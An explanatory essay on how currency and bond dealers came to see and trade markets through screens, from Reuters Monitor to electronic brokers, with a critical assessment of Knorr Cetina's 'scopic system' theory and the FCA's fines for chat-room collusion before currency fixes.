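# How Currency and Bond Dealers See Markets Through Screens

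## Who are these dealers, and what is on their screens?

Currency dealers and bond dealers work for banks and stand ready to buy and sell on the bank's own account. Currency dealers exchange one currency for another, and bond dealers trade the tradable debts of governments and companies. Most of this business takes place over the counter, which means that two parties strike a deal with each other, directly or through an intermediary, instead of sending orders to a central exchange. Dealers have no trading hall where they can see the market, and since the 1970s they have watched it on screens. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina and the former trader Urs Bruegger studied dealers at work, and Knorr Cetina later called the arrangement a "scopic system", one that assembles the market as well as displaying it. Whether that is right depends largely on what dealers do and what their screens show.

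### Quoting, holding and covering

A dealer's basic task is to quote a two-way price. When a caller asks for dollars against Swiss francs, the dealer names a bid, at which the bank will buy dollars, and a slightly higher offer, at which it will sell them. The gap between the two prices is the spread. The caller doesn't have to say beforehand whether they want to buy or sell, so the dealer has to quote prices at which the bank is willing to do either.

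Suppose the pair is the dollar and the Deutschmark in the mid-1990s. Euromoney's *FX*, an article from that period, put the usual spread at 0.0002 marks per dollar. A dealer quotes 1.5000 bid and 1.5002 offer for ten million dollars, and the caller "hits" the bid, meaning sells at that price. The bank has paid 15,000,000 marks and is now long ten million dollars, a position that gains or loses with every move in the rate. (If the caller had bought, the bank would be short.) If another client then buys the same amount at 1.5002, the bank receives 15,002,000 marks and keeps 2,000. Otherwise the dealer must cover the position by selling to another dealer at that dealer's bid. If the market has not moved, that bid is 1.5000 and the bank breaks even. If the dollar has slipped to 1.4990, the sale brings 14,990,000 marks, a loss of 10,000, which is five times what the spread could have earned.

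Two or three years earlier, Euromoney reported, the spread had been five-hundredths of a pfennig. The same pair of client trades would then have earned 5,000 marks against the same risk. As spreads narrow, a dealer depends less on the margin between bid and offer and more on knowing the current price and where it will go next. Some dealers do not cover at once because they expect the price to move in their favour. In *How are Global Markets Global?*, the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina describes currency dealers as taking positions to profit from price differences while continuing to offer trades to others, even against their own position if necessary.

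A bond dealer also quotes both a buying and a selling price and carries the risk, but bonds are less uniform than currencies. Any dollars can settle a dollar sale. A single government may have dozens of bonds outstanding, each with its own interest rate and repayment date, and a dealer who sells one that the bank does not own has to find or borrow that specific bond. Many bonds rarely trade, and clients commonly send a request for quote to a few dealers and choose among the answers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks and gathers the main statistics on currency trading, reports in *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) that the currency market is more liquid than bond markets, has a wider range of trading venues and does more of its trading electronically.

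Dealers sit close together. On the floors that Knorr Cetina and Bruegger studied, about 200 traders in Zurich and 800 in New York dealt in stocks, bonds and currencies. Up to a fifth of them traded currencies. Currency deals ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to more than a hundred million. When a dealer went home with a position open, a colleague in the next time zone took it over.

### The currency dealer's screens around 2000

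In *Traders' Engagement with Markets*, Knorr Cetina and Bruegger describe the contents of one such desk, at a Swiss bank that ranked among the most profitable in currency trading. Each dealer faced up to five screens.

| On the screen | What the dealer sees there | Can the dealer trade on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic broker | The best bid and offer for each currency pair, without names | Yes, at the price shown |
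| Conversational dealing | Typed messages exchanged with one dealer at another bank | Yes, at the price the two agree |
| Contributed prices | Prices that banks around the world post | No, they are indicative |
| Own position | Long and short holdings, recent deals, running profit and loss | No |
| News | Headlines, economic commentary, interpretation | No |
| Internal bulletin board | What colleagues have seen or heard, including confidential remarks on other players | No |

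The central service was the electronic broker, which automatically collected orders from many banks, ranked them and displayed the best. Dealers could trade on a displayed price by pressing a button, and Euromoney noted that the machine printed the ticket itself. On EBS, the system these dealers used, the other side stayed anonymous until the deal was done.

Conversational dealing looks more like e-mail, or the instant messaging that came later. One dealer contacts another through a Reuters network and asks for a price; the other types a bid and an offer; the first buys, sells or declines. Either the deal goes through in seconds or the quoting dealer presses an interrupt key to withdraw the price. Only the two dealers see the price. A dealer checks the electronic broker before quoting a price in a conversation. Dealers also used the conversation window to trade gossip and analysis with friends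 at other banks.

Contributed prices, by contrast, are indicative. A bank that posts one signals interest in dealing near that level but is not bound to honour it. These prices show roughly where the market stands, and a dealer who wants to act on one must still contact the bank and ask for a quote.

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger arrange all this in circles around the dealer's attention. Dealing prices and incoming conversations are innermost. Indicative prices, account information and news that bears on the day's story come next, and the remaining headlines and commentary are outermost. This order fits what a dealer needs in order to quote, though news could evidently move inwards when it mattered. Dealers also still heard prices, which a human "voice broker" shouted continuously over an intercom on the same desks.

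It is harder to say how much of the trading went through each window. The dealers whom Knorr Cetina interviewed estimated that roughly 80 per cent or more of their trades passed through the electronic broker. EBS itself claimed 60 per cent of all brokered turnover between banks in spot currency, meaning currency for prompt delivery, according to WatersTechnology's *Electronic Brokers Get 'Best Banks' Seal of Approval*, a trade-press report on a 2001 survey. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the dealers were estimating their own trades while EBS was describing only the brokered part of the market. Both still put the electronic broker well ahead of the human one.

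### How the market reached the screen

Until 1971 the Bretton Woods agreement kept exchange rates more or less fixed, and companies exchanged currency mainly to pay bills. When the agreement broke down, rates began to move and banks began to trade on the movements, without computers. Knorr Cetina describes a trading room of the time as desks, telephone lines and a calculating machine, perhaps with a booth in the middle for international calls, which the telephone company had to place. A ticker printed some fifty metres of headlines and prices a day. A former chief of trading told her that he phoned around Europe every morning for opening rates, which the traders converted into Swiss francs and wrote on big sheets of paper mounted on wall boards. The first screens on these floors only displayed pictures of the sheets.

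Dealers in such a room could therefore see only a list of the room's own telephone and telex calls, which was already going out of date. Prices differed from city to city, and a dealer had to establish them again for each deal.

Reuters, the British news agency, changed this with a system called Monitor. It began service on 25 June 1973 with about thirty clients in London, according to The Baron's *Reuter Monitor*, an engineer's recollection on a website for former Reuters staff. A bank owned one or more "pages", each with a four-letter code (BAXX held Barclays' exchange rates) and twelve rows of 64 capital letters and figures. When the bank changed a number, the change appeared, highlighted, on every terminal in the world that had the page open. Reuters charged banks for posting their rates and charged others for reading them. The idea was risky because it relied on competitors advertising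 to one another, and The Baron's *Reuters technical development chronology 1970-1974* records that Monitor launched with only five contributors when Reuters had planned for fifteen. The breakthrough came in the spring of 1974, when Reuters signed 109 contracts between March and June, according to The Baron's *Richard Nixon's role in creating Thomson Reuters* (2008).

Monitor showed dealers where the market was. In Knorr Cetina's account, prices suddenly became available to everyone connected, and the old business of profiting from price differences between cities dwindled because dealers could now see the differences and quickly traded them away. The engineer recalls two limits on this. A bank could tell Reuters which competitors were not to see its pages, so dealers at different banks did not all see quite the same prices. Clients were also reluctant to spend time typing in new rates, and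 Reuters' sales staff had to coax them to keep their pages current. An indicative price might therefore be old as well as non-binding. The sources also disagree about when Monitor began to carry news. Knorr Cetina says it did so from the beginning, while The Baron dates the money news feed to 1975. The later date is more credible for a proper news service, since the engineer joined Reuters in 1974 and worked on the system, even if the early pages had a corner for alerts.

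Dealers still traded by telephone and telex. Trading moved to the screen in 1981, when Reuters opened its Monitor Dealing Service, the first form of conversational dealing. Two dealers could now conclude a deal in two to four seconds. The service started small, with 145 institutional customers according to Knorr Cetina and 120 according to The Baron's *Reuters technical development chronology 1980-1984*, and for some time Reuters considered cancelling it.

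The difficulties were social and legal as much as technical. Late in the project the developers added a "deal key", because if the line failed at the wrong moment neither dealer could be sure whether they had traded. The interrupt key at first caused friction between dealers who had not expected a price to disappear while they hesitated. By 1983 the service had more than 550 subscribers in 24 countries, who made some 10,000 calls a day. A typical dealer had three screens. Reuters followed it in 1989 with Dealing 2000-1. According to the South China Morning Post's *Reuters dealing service wins approval of money brokers*, the new system let a dealer hold four conversations at once, up from two on the older one.

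The dealing service added another bank's firm price, in writing, and a record of the deal to the display, but only for two people at a time. A third dealer looking for the best price at that moment could still check Monitor's indicative pages or telephone a voice broker. According to the BIS, brokers searched among their clients for someone with the opposite interest, which saved a dealer from ringing round and from showing both a bid and an offer.

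Electronic brokers automated that search in the early 1990s. (The same BIS account dates Reuters' electronic broking to 1989, the year of Dealing 2000-1, but the prices displayed on that system were still only indicative.) Reuters called its version Dealing 2000-2, and in a 1997 press release described it as automated matching with Reuters as the broker. Thirteen banks led by Citibank set up EBS as a rival because they feared that Reuters would come to control dealing technology. EBS opened on 15 September 1993, and FX Markets' *Two-Year Anniversary Shows EBS Ahead In Market Share* reported that it had apparently overtaken Dealing 2000-2 within two years. At about the same time, however, Euromoney reported that Reuters still had half of the electronic market and 4,500 desks to EBS's 1,500, so it is uncertain who led in the mid-1990s.

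The electronic broker showed every subscriber the best price available at that moment, without their having to ask anyone. Small banks no longer had to go to a large one for a price, and according to Euromoney, many of them stopped quoting two-way prices and took the prices on the screen. Fewer than fifteen players still quoted two-way prices continuously. One chief dealer complained that EBS was giving away too much information.

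### Bloomberg and the bond desk

According to The Baron, Reuters extended Monitor to bonds in 1975 and to US government securities in 1978, so that bond dealers too could look at pages of other people's prices. But dealers can learn rather little about a bond from its price alone. To compare a bond that matures in three years with one that matures in ten, a dealer has to convert each price into a yield, the annual return to a buyer who holds the bond until repayment.

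That calculation gave Michael Bloomberg his opening. The investment bank Salomon Brothers laid him off in 1981, and The Baron reports that he then started an information company. Salomon was a major bond-trading firm, and Bloomberg knew what its traders lacked. His first large customer was the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch, and the terminal he built for it combined prices of US government bonds with tools to analyse them. He later added news, messaging and other markets. By 2001, Knorr Cetina reports, his company had more than 150,000 terminals installed and Reuters had more than 300,000, across all markets.

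### The market and the desk today

The currency market that the Zurich dealers watched turned over about 1.2 trillion dollars a day in 2001. In April 2025 the figure was 9.5 trillion, according to *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025), the BIS analysis of its latest three-yearly survey. That is 27 per cent more than in 2022, and nearly eight times the 2001 figure, which covered a narrower range of contracts. The same analysis attributes about 1.5 trillion of the April 2025 figure to the rush of trading after the United States announced sweeping tariffs.

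Currency trading has shown no sign of collapse since. In *FX Volume Rises Again*, Lambert (2026) adds up surveys from seven financial centres for April 2026 and gets 9.15 trillion dollars a day. From this he infers a worldwide total above 11 trillion, assuming the seven centres have kept their share of the world's trading. This is a journalist's estimate, and BIS has not measured the world total again.

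The mix of trades affects what a screen has to show. BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025) gives preliminary results in which spot trades made up 31 per cent of turnover. Swaps, in which two parties exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later, had the largest share, at 42 per cent. Dealers did 46 per cent of the total with one another and half with other financial firms, such as smaller banks, investment managers and hedge funds. The United Kingdom handled about 38 per cent of turnover.

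The closest recent description of the desk is BIS's survey of how currency trades get done, which covers the venues a desk can connect to but not the layout of its screens. Customers can trade on more than fifteen multi-dealer platforms, as well as on single-dealer platforms. Over a dozen non-bank firms quote prices alongside the banks, mostly through trading programs. Traders use aggregators, software that gathers prices from many venues into one view. A present-day desk therefore probably has a combined panel of prices where the single EBS window used to be, next to incoming client requests and the bank's own position.

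That position has also become more important to watch. Dealers now match more than 80 per cent of their customers' trades against one another inside the bank, without sending them to an outside venue, a practice called internalisation. Customers still speak to a dealer when they want to move a large amount quietly or need unusual terms. Electronic trading accounts for 59 per cent of turnover in the BIS figures, a share that has hardly changed since 2022. Knorr Cetina observed around 2000 that nearly all deals took place on screen, but she was watching dealers trade mostly spot currency with other banks, while the BIS figure covers every instrument and every kind of customer.

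Electronic brokers have lost much of the trading that once made them central to a dealer's desk. *The foreign exchange market* (Chaboud, Rime and Sushko, 2023) finds that the main interdealer electronic brokers now carry only a small fraction of the world's spot trading, though market participants still regard them as the main place where prices form.

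## What is a scopic system, and how does it assemble the market?

Currency dealers watch the electronic broker partly because other dealers watch it, and every trade they make there changes what all of them see next. Knorr Cetina based a theory of markets on this feedback loop. She took the word "scopic" from the Greek verb for seeing, as in "periscope", and used it for systems in which equipment, software and people collect dispersed activity, project it onto screens and let viewers act on it there. A periscope shows things that exist without it, but in her view the market has largely moved onto the dealers' screens.

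### From scattered trades to a shared display

A scopic system first collects information. Banks enter orders, dealers type prices and messages, news agencies send headlines, and statistical offices release figures at set hours. Knorr Cetina compares the system to a set of crystals that gather light and focus it on one surface, from which it can travel out again in many directions. Market data companies such as Reuters, Bloomberg and Telerate do most of the collecting. Dealers also contribute by supplying prices and acting as informants for the companies that describe the market to them.

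The system then projects what it has collected to all connected dealers at nearly the same moment. *Global Microstructures* (Knorr Cetina and Bruegger, 2002) calls this effect appresentation, a term borrowed from the social philosopher Alfred Schutz and his co-author Thomas Luckmann for bringing near what is distant and otherwise invisible. A dealer in Zurich cannot see a bank in Singapore selling dollars, but a lower price on the electronic broker and a line of text from a colleague reveal the sale in time for the dealer to respond. The paper uses the term "response presence" for the ability of dealers in different cities to react to one another, and to the same display, in real time.

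Schutz pictured two people watching a bird in flight. Neither knows what the other is thinking, but each can tell that the other is following the same bird, so each can say "we" saw it. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger replace the bird with the market on the screen. Schutz thought both watchers had to be in the same place, but dealers only need to receive the same feed at the same time.

Dealers can learn little from prices alone about why they are moving, so the screens also provide context. On one bank's internal bulletin board, Tokyo passed on a rumour at 2.24 in the morning that the French central bank was in the market. At 3.29 Singapore reported that it had bought 50 million dollars against Swiss francs, at 1.3895, for a German bank. Zurich added a note at 7.02 about what the Swiss National Bank was doing, and at 7.19 London reported a purchase of marks for a Scandinavian client. Two of these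 four entries are simply trades, which become information for other dealers once a colleague posts them.

Finally, the dealers trade on the same screens. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger call these exchanges performative, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for utterances that carry out an action. A dealer buys currency, for example, by typing "mine" in reply to a quoted price. The system then adds the trade to the material it collects, and the process starts again.

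Knorr Cetina calls such a system reflexive because people respond to the projected picture and their responses go back into it. Television also gathers distant events, and its viewers may come to react to the broadcast more than to the events themselves, but their reactions do not change the pictures. A dealer's reaction can return to the display within seconds, and other dealers then react to it. Nobody directs the dealers and they need not know one another, which is why she distinguishes this kind of coordination from networks of relationships.

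### One deal, from request to response

At 9.23 Greenwich time on 25 November 1996, a dealer at a bank in London contacted the Zurich dealer who handled dollars against Swiss francs. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger reprint the deal, which took three short messages. The London dealer asked for a price for ten million dollars. The Zurich dealer typed "6267", which meant that the Zurich bank would buy dollars at 1.4062 francs each and sell them at 1.4067. The London dealer typed "67" to buy ten million dollars for 14,067,000 francs. The system added a standard confirmation, with payment due two days later. Such exchanges take twenty seconds or less.

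According to the paper, the message "6267" set the exchange rate between banks worldwide at that moment. This seems too strong, since only two dealers could read the conversation. The paper's account of how the price reached others is more cautious. People at the Zurich bank saw the rate on its internal network, and dealers elsewhere learned of it indirectly through the electronic broker, which showed the price of the last deal. The deal did not take place on the broker, so the link presumably ran through whatever the Zurich dealer did next.

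Invented figures can illustrate the rest of the loop. Suppose the Zurich dealer held no dollars beforehand and is now short ten million. On the electronic broker, the best offer is 1.4066 for ten million dollars, and the next best is 1.4068. He takes the first, which covers his position and leaves the bank 1,000 francs ahead. His purchase also uses up that offer, so every subscriber now sees 1.4068 as the best offer. A dealer in Frankfurt was about to quote a client 1.4062 and 1.4067. Dollars sold at 1.4067 would now cost more to buy back, so the Frankfurt dealer quotes 1.4064 and 1.4069 instead. The dealer may also enter a buy order on the electronic broker, which would change the display again.

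The London bank's demand for dollars has now affected a client in Frankfurt, although nobody in Frankfurt knows who wanted the dollars or why. An economist would expect this, since prices in any market pass on the effects of demand without the reasons. Knorr Cetina adds that it happens on a shared screen. The Frankfurt dealer saw the price change on a screen that everyone else was also watching, and could have traded on it there and then, rather than hearing about it through a chain of contacts.

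### A market that exists while dealers update it

Later that morning a bank in Milan asked the Zurich bank for a price for five million dollars. The Zurich dealer quoted 63 and 64 (the last two digits of his buying and selling prices) and got no answer. He protested in capital letters that this was spot trading, where people are supposed to respond at once. Milan apologised, explained that a customer had caused the delay, and typed "my risk", which released Zurich from its price. When Milan asked again, the dealer quoted 62 and 63. Milan sold at 62 and received 500 francs less than it would have at the first quote.

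A price in this market lasts only as long as somebody is willing to trade at it, which may be a couple of seconds. Knorr Cetina extends this point to the whole display and calls the market a flow. She compares it to a carpet that rolls out in small sections in front of the dealers. Its threads come together only as someone steps on them, and they unravel again behind the dealer's back. Each state of the screen replaces the last with new content, so she thinks it would be misleading to compare the market to a river, which moves the same water from one place to another. She also likens the market to a text that many people are writing at once and that extends only as far as they have written.

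The flow also travels around the world. A New York dealer who comes in at eight in the morning finds a market that dealers in Asia and Europe have changed overnight. The dealer learns what has happened from closing rates, volume figures, and messages from colleagues in earlier time zones. Dealers in options, which give a right to buy or sell later at an agreed price, cannot close their accounts every night, so they may hand a "global book" of contracts to the next office and discuss by telephone how to manage it.

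Knorr Cetina writes that the market arrives "whole" in each time zone, though she admits that this is a simplification. She also describes a period after New York closes and before Tokyo becomes busy when there is little or no trading in either city. If the market existed only through constant updating, it would nearly stop existing for part of every day. Dealers keep it going through those hours with records, summaries and the expectation that others will soon start trading again. The image of the carpet fits the prices of an active morning much better than an option that expires in three months.

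### The fieldwork in Zurich

Knorr Cetina was already well known as a sociologist of science when she turned to financial markets in the mid-1990s, according to the introduction to an interview by Preda and Knorr Cetina (2022). Bruegger spent twelve months in 1996 as a participant observer at the largest of three banks in Zurich, joining in the trading floor's work 60 per cent of the time. From May 1997 the two went back together twelve times to watch without taking part, and they had spent 36 full days doing so by the time they wrote *Global Microstructures*.

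They also interviewed about two-thirds of that bank's roughly forty dealers and salespeople once a year until December 2000. This produced ninety tapes of an hour and a half each, 62 of them from dealers and the rest from managers, analysts and salespeople. The banks automatically saved typed conversations, and the researchers collected many of these and analysed a hundred.

The detailed evidence about dealing comes mainly from one large bank. A second bank in the same city, smaller in currency trading, served as a check, with seven tapes of interviews and some observation. Its dealers used the same dealing systems, and the researchers found no difference in how they faced their screens or conducted their conversations. The third, a private bank, supplied material only on investment management and financial analysis.

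Knorr Cetina and Bruegger acknowledge that the number and location of the trading floors they studied may limit how far their results apply, so they asked dealers who had recently moved or travelled what was different elsewhere. The dealers mentioned working hours, local knowledge and the volume of trading in local currencies, but described trading practices and technology as practically identical. Their testimony is useful because they would know, but it is still only testimony, and it comes from dealers at similar banks.

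The researchers picked the hundred transcripts at random, but only from those the dealers had agreed to release, and they could not choose random periods of the day, the year or the market cycle. They give no figure for the share of deals between long-standing partners. Nearly all the people they studied were men, and no dealer was over 33.

The timing of the study may matter more for the theory than any of this. By 1996 the screens were already on the desks, so the researchers could not watch the same dealers work without them. For earlier trading, they relied on published history and the memories of older participants, including retired chief traders aged 55 to 85. The observation is therefore strong evidence of how dealers worked with screens, but the claim that screens changed the market from one kind into another has to rest on the historical material.

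### What the stock ticker already did

Before screens, the stock ticker, a nineteenth-century telegraph printer, sent the same prices to many people. Knorr Cetina refers readers to the sociologist Alex Preda for its history. *The Temporalization of Financial Markets* (Knorr Cetina and Preda, 2007) argues that some markets moved from networks to a scopic form of coordination. In a network, information passes through "pipes" from one party to another. A scopic mechanism collects things and presents them to a large audience at the same time.

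Preda's ticker was a pipe that carried prices from the exchange to brokers' offices. But it also seems to meet much of the definition of a scopic system, because its subscribers read nearly the same tape at nearly the same time and could follow a price as it changed. If presenting prices to many observers at once is enough to make a system scopic, stock markets had such a system a century before Reuters launched Monitor.

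The clearer difference is that brokers could not trade through the ticker. To act on a price, they had to send an order back to the exchange by some other route, and people on the exchange floor then made the trade. The tape reported on a market that a visitor could walk into. Currency dealers had no such floor, so the main differences between their screens and the ticker are that the screens gathered prices from many places and accepted trades.

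| Device | Where its prices came from | Who saw the same thing | Could they trade on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ticker | One exchange | All subscribers | No |
| Price sheets on the wall | The room's own calls to other banks | One trading room | No |
| Reuters Monitor, 1973 | Pages posted by many banks | Subscribers, unless a bank barred them | No |
| Monitor Dealing Service, 1981 | One other dealer | Two dealers | Yes |
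| Electronic broker, early 1990s | Orders from many banks | All subscribers, for the best prices | Yes |

Knorr Cetina writes that after 1981 the market was no longer in a network of many places but in a single one, the screen. The devices in the table suggest a later date, because only the electronic broker combined the shared display and trading in one device. In the 1980s, a dealer could make a deal in a conversation and then type a new rate on the bank's Monitor page, but banks often neglected those pages, so the display reflected deals slowly and with gaps.

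This is consistent with her broader account, which treats the whole collection of screens as the scopic system. But some of the properties she attributes to "the screen" in general belonged to the electronic broker in particular. The broker's prices and the news feeds looked the same from one bank to the next, while typed conversations, positions and internal bulletin boards differed. Knorr Cetina says that banks everywhere had identical screens, but her article with Bruegger more precisely describes the common prices and news as identical and the information that dealers got through personal contacts as only overlapping.

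### Is there a market behind the screen?

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger put the theory in its boldest form when they write that market reality has "no existence independent from the informational presentation of the market on screen". In her later chapter, Knorr Cetina says the system effectively eliminates the reality that came before it by absorbing every relevant part of the dealers' specialised world.

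There is a good case for this view when it comes to dealing prices. The electronic broker is not copying an official rate set elsewhere. A firm price on the screen is an offer to trade, and a dealer who takes it has traded at that price. Dealers must honour even a price they typed by mistake if the other side replies within about two seconds and they have not interrupted in time.

Other items on the same screens are more like the weather map. Tokyo's rumour about the French central bank was either true or false, and posting it could not make the bank a buyer. The same goes for a headline about unemployment. Knorr Cetina plays this down. She argues that something on a screen counts as information because it is new compared with what came before, and that correspondence with an independent reality is not the key. Novelty may well be what catches a dealer's eye, but dealers must also care about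 accuracy, since one who buys on a false rumour is likely to lose money when the correction arrives. The display mixes offers, which dealers make good by honouring them, with reports that can be wrong, and the boldest claim treats them as one kind of thing.

The trades also outlast their display. After the London deal scrolled out of view on 25 November, one bank still owed the other ten million dollars and was owed 14,067,000 francs in return, both due on the 27th. These debts would have remained even if every screen in Zurich and London had gone blank in the meantime, though the two banks would have had trouble finding out what they owed.

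Some of the evidence against the claim comes from Knorr Cetina's own chapter. She notes that dealers may turn to the telephone when the electronics break down. They could hardly do so if the market existed only on the screen, although a telephone market would surely be slower and patchier. She also reports that dealers regard knowledge of orders and flows as objective, and contrast it with "taking a view", which they regard as subjective. An order here is a client's standing request to trade once the price reaches a certain level, and a flow is the amount that then changes hands. A company taking over a foreign firm, for example, may need a very large sum in another currency, and a dealer who learns of this early has an advantage because the price does not yet reflect it. To dealers, Knorr Cetina writes, orders and flows are part of the market "as an independent reality".

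A defender of the theory could reply that a waiting order joins the market only when it moves a price or dealers find out about it. That would make the claim true, but only by defining the market as whatever appears to dealers. It is then trivially true that nothing else is the market, but this leaves out the more interesting point that something outside the display can affect what happens on it.

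The interviews are evidence of how dealers experience the market. One trader in Zurich called it "a life form" and "a greater being", sometimes coherent and sometimes dispersed, and agreed when Knorr Cetina asked whether it had a meaning independent of him. In the same exchange he described it as the sum of its parts. Another trader, asked what the market was for him, answered "everything". Knorr Cetina takes this to mean the many things that appear on financial screens. But the trader's list starts with "How loudly he's screaming, how excited he gets", which a dealer hears from across the room or through a broker's intercom.

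The conclusions that the fieldwork supports are narrower than the philosophy but still substantial. Dealers at a leading bank faced their screens nearly all day, made nearly all their trades on them, and worked out their next price from the prices displayed there. They had no better source for finding out where the market was. The idea that the market is a being, or a world with nothing outside it, is an interpretation. It captures how absorbing the work was, but observing dealers could not establish it.

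### The synthetic situation

A later version of the theory does not depend on the boldest claim. Knorr Cetina presented it in a lecture in Boston in August 2008 and published it as *The Synthetic Situation* (Knorr, 2009). She starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's definition of a social situation as a physical area in which people can see and hear one another. A synthetic situation also includes electronic projections on screens, which bring in information from outside the room and, with it, new demands for a response. For instance, when another bank asks a dealer for a price, the system beeps and opens a window at the side of the screen, and the dealer has to answer someone nobody in the room can see.

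She draws on currency trading and other cases to distinguish four types of synthetic situation. These situations consist largely of information, and they are fluid, meaning that their content may keep changing while participants deal with it. Participants may also come to treat the projected part of the situation as another party, as did the trader who called the market a greater being. Goffman's participants were together in one room, but those in a synthetic situation may share a time instead, as the dealers in London and Zurich did for the twenty seconds in which they traded.

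In this version, screens add to the ordinary situation, and the article still treats participants' bodies as important. A synthetic situation can therefore include a ringing telephone, a shouting colleague and a client's order that has not yet appeared on any screen, all of which were present in the Zurich dealing rooms.

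## Did screens replace relationships between dealers?

A dealer who took a price on the electronic broker learned who the other party was only after the deal. This challenged the view of many sociologists of markets that trade follows relationships between people or firms that know each other. Knorr Cetina concluded that this view no longer fit currency dealing.

### Pipes and scopes

Network sociologists start from the ties between market participants. Wayne Baker studied trading networks in a securities market, Harrison White wrote about how producers watch one another, and Joel Podolny described ties as "pipes". Knorr Cetina and Bruegger summarise this tradition as holding that exchange tends to take place through relationships of trust and loyalty, which also influence its outcome. A dealer in such a market finds a price by asking someone, and the answer may depend on who is asking.

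Knorr Cetina's reply took its slogan from the title of *From Pipes to Scopes* (Knorr, 2003). She accepts that currency dealers have friends and that what she calls a "flow market" may contain networks. But she argues that networks are no longer the main way the market is organised, because dealers respond to a display that all of them can see.

White fits awkwardly on the other side of this argument. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger quote him as saying that participants "watch each other within a market", which sounds more like a shared display than a pipe. He was writing about producers, who can presumably observe a competitor without a personal connection to it.

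Knorr Cetina also states her own claim more strongly in some places than in others. She writes at one point that screens led to a "replacement" of network markets, and at another that the new form of coordination includes networks but "vastly transcends them". Her article with Bruegger takes the weaker position, that ties reinforce the coordination among dealers but are not its basis. If screens replaced networks, a dealer's contacts should make little difference to what the dealer knows or does, whereas contacts could still matter a great deal if screens only transcended networks.

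Knorr Cetina and Preda call network coordination "relational and selective". By this standard, it differs from scopic coordination in who else can see a message, not in whether the message appears on a screen.

### What the anonymous trades prove

Knorr Cetina's main evidence is the dealers' estimate that about 80 per cent of their trades went through the electronic broker. Two friends might trade with each other there, but their friendship could not affect the deal. Relationships could therefore directly affect at most a fifth of trades. Even in those, a bank accredited to deal up to a certain limit could approach any other bank on the conversational system without knowing anyone there.

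Dealers distinguished their contacts from the market. One described the market on screen as "probably like 99.99999% anonymous". Knorr Cetina and Bruegger add that trading had shifted further towards the electronic broker since the euro was introduced, although dealers at the second Zurich bank thought this trend was levelling off.

The estimate measures how dealers carried out their trades and gives little information about why they made them. Suppose a friend tells a dealer that someone is selling a large amount of dollars, and the dealer then sells ten million dollars to a stranger through the electronic broker. This trade belongs to the anonymous 80 per cent, although the dealer would not have made it without the friend. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger recognise this connection, describing conversations between dealers as filling the gaps between trades and supplying the background for deals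 on the electronic broker. The 80 per cent is therefore good evidence that dealers did not need relationships to carry out trades, but not that they could decide what to trade without them.

Her other evidence is that price differences between cities nearly disappeared once dealers could see them on Monitor. This supports her view more strongly than the 80 per cent figure does, because it concerns a result of trading. If a dealer's price still depended mainly on whom the dealer knew, well-connected dealers should have kept getting noticeably better prices than others.

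Knorr Cetina gives no figures for these differences before or after the screens arrived, but the mechanism is simple and plausible. It applies only to the current price. All dealers may see that a dollar costs 1.4067 francs while only two of them know about the order that will move it.

### Gifts of information

On 25 November 1996, a few hours after the three-message deal described earlier, the Zurich dealer in dollars and Swiss francs had a quite different conversation with a London dealer at a large American investment bank. The Zurich dealer first warned that the dollar was moving lower. The London dealer then asked to sell 15 million dollars.

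The London dealer asked to sell, which gave up the protection of a two-way quote, and the Zurich dealer named a single price. They also skipped the standard confirmation. Afterwards the Zurich dealer mentioned that his floor was buying around 150 million marks against francs, that the rate looked close to its top, and that he thought another Swiss bank was selling.

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger interpret such exchanges as gifts. Dealers pass on information without asking for payment, but expect something useful in return later. Here the London dealer received a warning, a good price and news of a large purchase under way. The Zurich dealer learned what an important bank was doing with its dollars. According to the interpretation the researchers obtained, keeping up this flow of information mattered more than making a profit on the trade.

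Other dealers could see none of this on the electronic broker. Yet screens also helped dealers form such relationships, including with people in other cities. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger found that dealers could come to trust one another without having met, and that they often met in person after getting to know each other electronically.

### A refused quote

Dealers also expected anyone who asked them for quotes to provide quotes in return, within limits, even when the trade was unwelcome. A dealer who regularly answered slowly, quoted wide spreads or stopped quoting when the market turned could lose the respect of other dealers, who might stop calling.

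Knorr Cetina and Bruegger illustrate this norm with an exchange about currency options. The caller had just bought an option for ten million Swiss francs and asked the same dealer for a price on three million German marks. The dealer had nothing to offer. The caller demanded to know whether the dealer had "ever heard from reciprocity" and threatened to cancel the first deal. The dealer apologised, still declined, and accepted the cancellation. The caller then said the relationship was over.

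The researchers took this exchange from the 1996 code of conduct of the dealers' international association, which printed it as an example, rather than recording it on the Zurich trading floor. They do not explain what the association wanted readers to learn from it, and they say they cannot tell how often dealers enforced their norms in conversations. The caller also behaved badly, since dealers are supposed to honour the deals they make. The exchange shows that dealers would have recognised the obligation, but not that refusals often ended relationships.

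Dealers can hold a refusal against someone only if they know who refused. On the electronic broker, a bank that did not want to trade placed no order, and nobody could blame it. Reciprocity therefore worked only in conversational dealing, where a dealer could use it to get a price from someone who would rather not have given one. This was presumably most valuable when the electronic broker showed few orders.

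### Chat rooms before the fix

The currency-benchmark cases are a harder test for both views, because the dealers involved had the shared display and private contacts at the same time. Investors often ask a bank to exchange currency at a "fix", a benchmark rate for a particular moment of the day. Two of the most widely used are the WM Reuters fix at 4 p.m. and the European Central Bank (ECB) fix at 1.15 p.m., both London time. The bank agrees to the trade before anyone knows the rate, which depends on trading around that moment. If the bank has to sell euros to its clients at the fix, it makes money by buying them for less beforehand, so it gains if the rate rises after it has started to buy.

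In November 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, fined five banks for failing to control their currency dealers. It fined Barclays in May 2015. Spot currency trading was unregulated at the time, as the FCA acknowledged, but banks still had a general duty to manage the risks of their business.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) on Citibank describes how dealers at rival banks shared information about their clients between 2008 and 2013. They told one another how much their clients wanted to buy or sell at the next fix. They also disclosed the levels of some clients' stop-loss orders, which tell a bank to trade once the rate reaches a set level. They used code words to identify clients, typically central banks, large companies, pension funds and hedge funds whose trades could move the market.

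Members of these groups clearly considered their ties to one another important. They kept some groups small and decided who could join. When one group considered admitting another dealer, a Citi dealer asked whether the newcomer would "protect us like we protect each other". A participant in a group described in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2015) on Barclays wrote, "we all die together".

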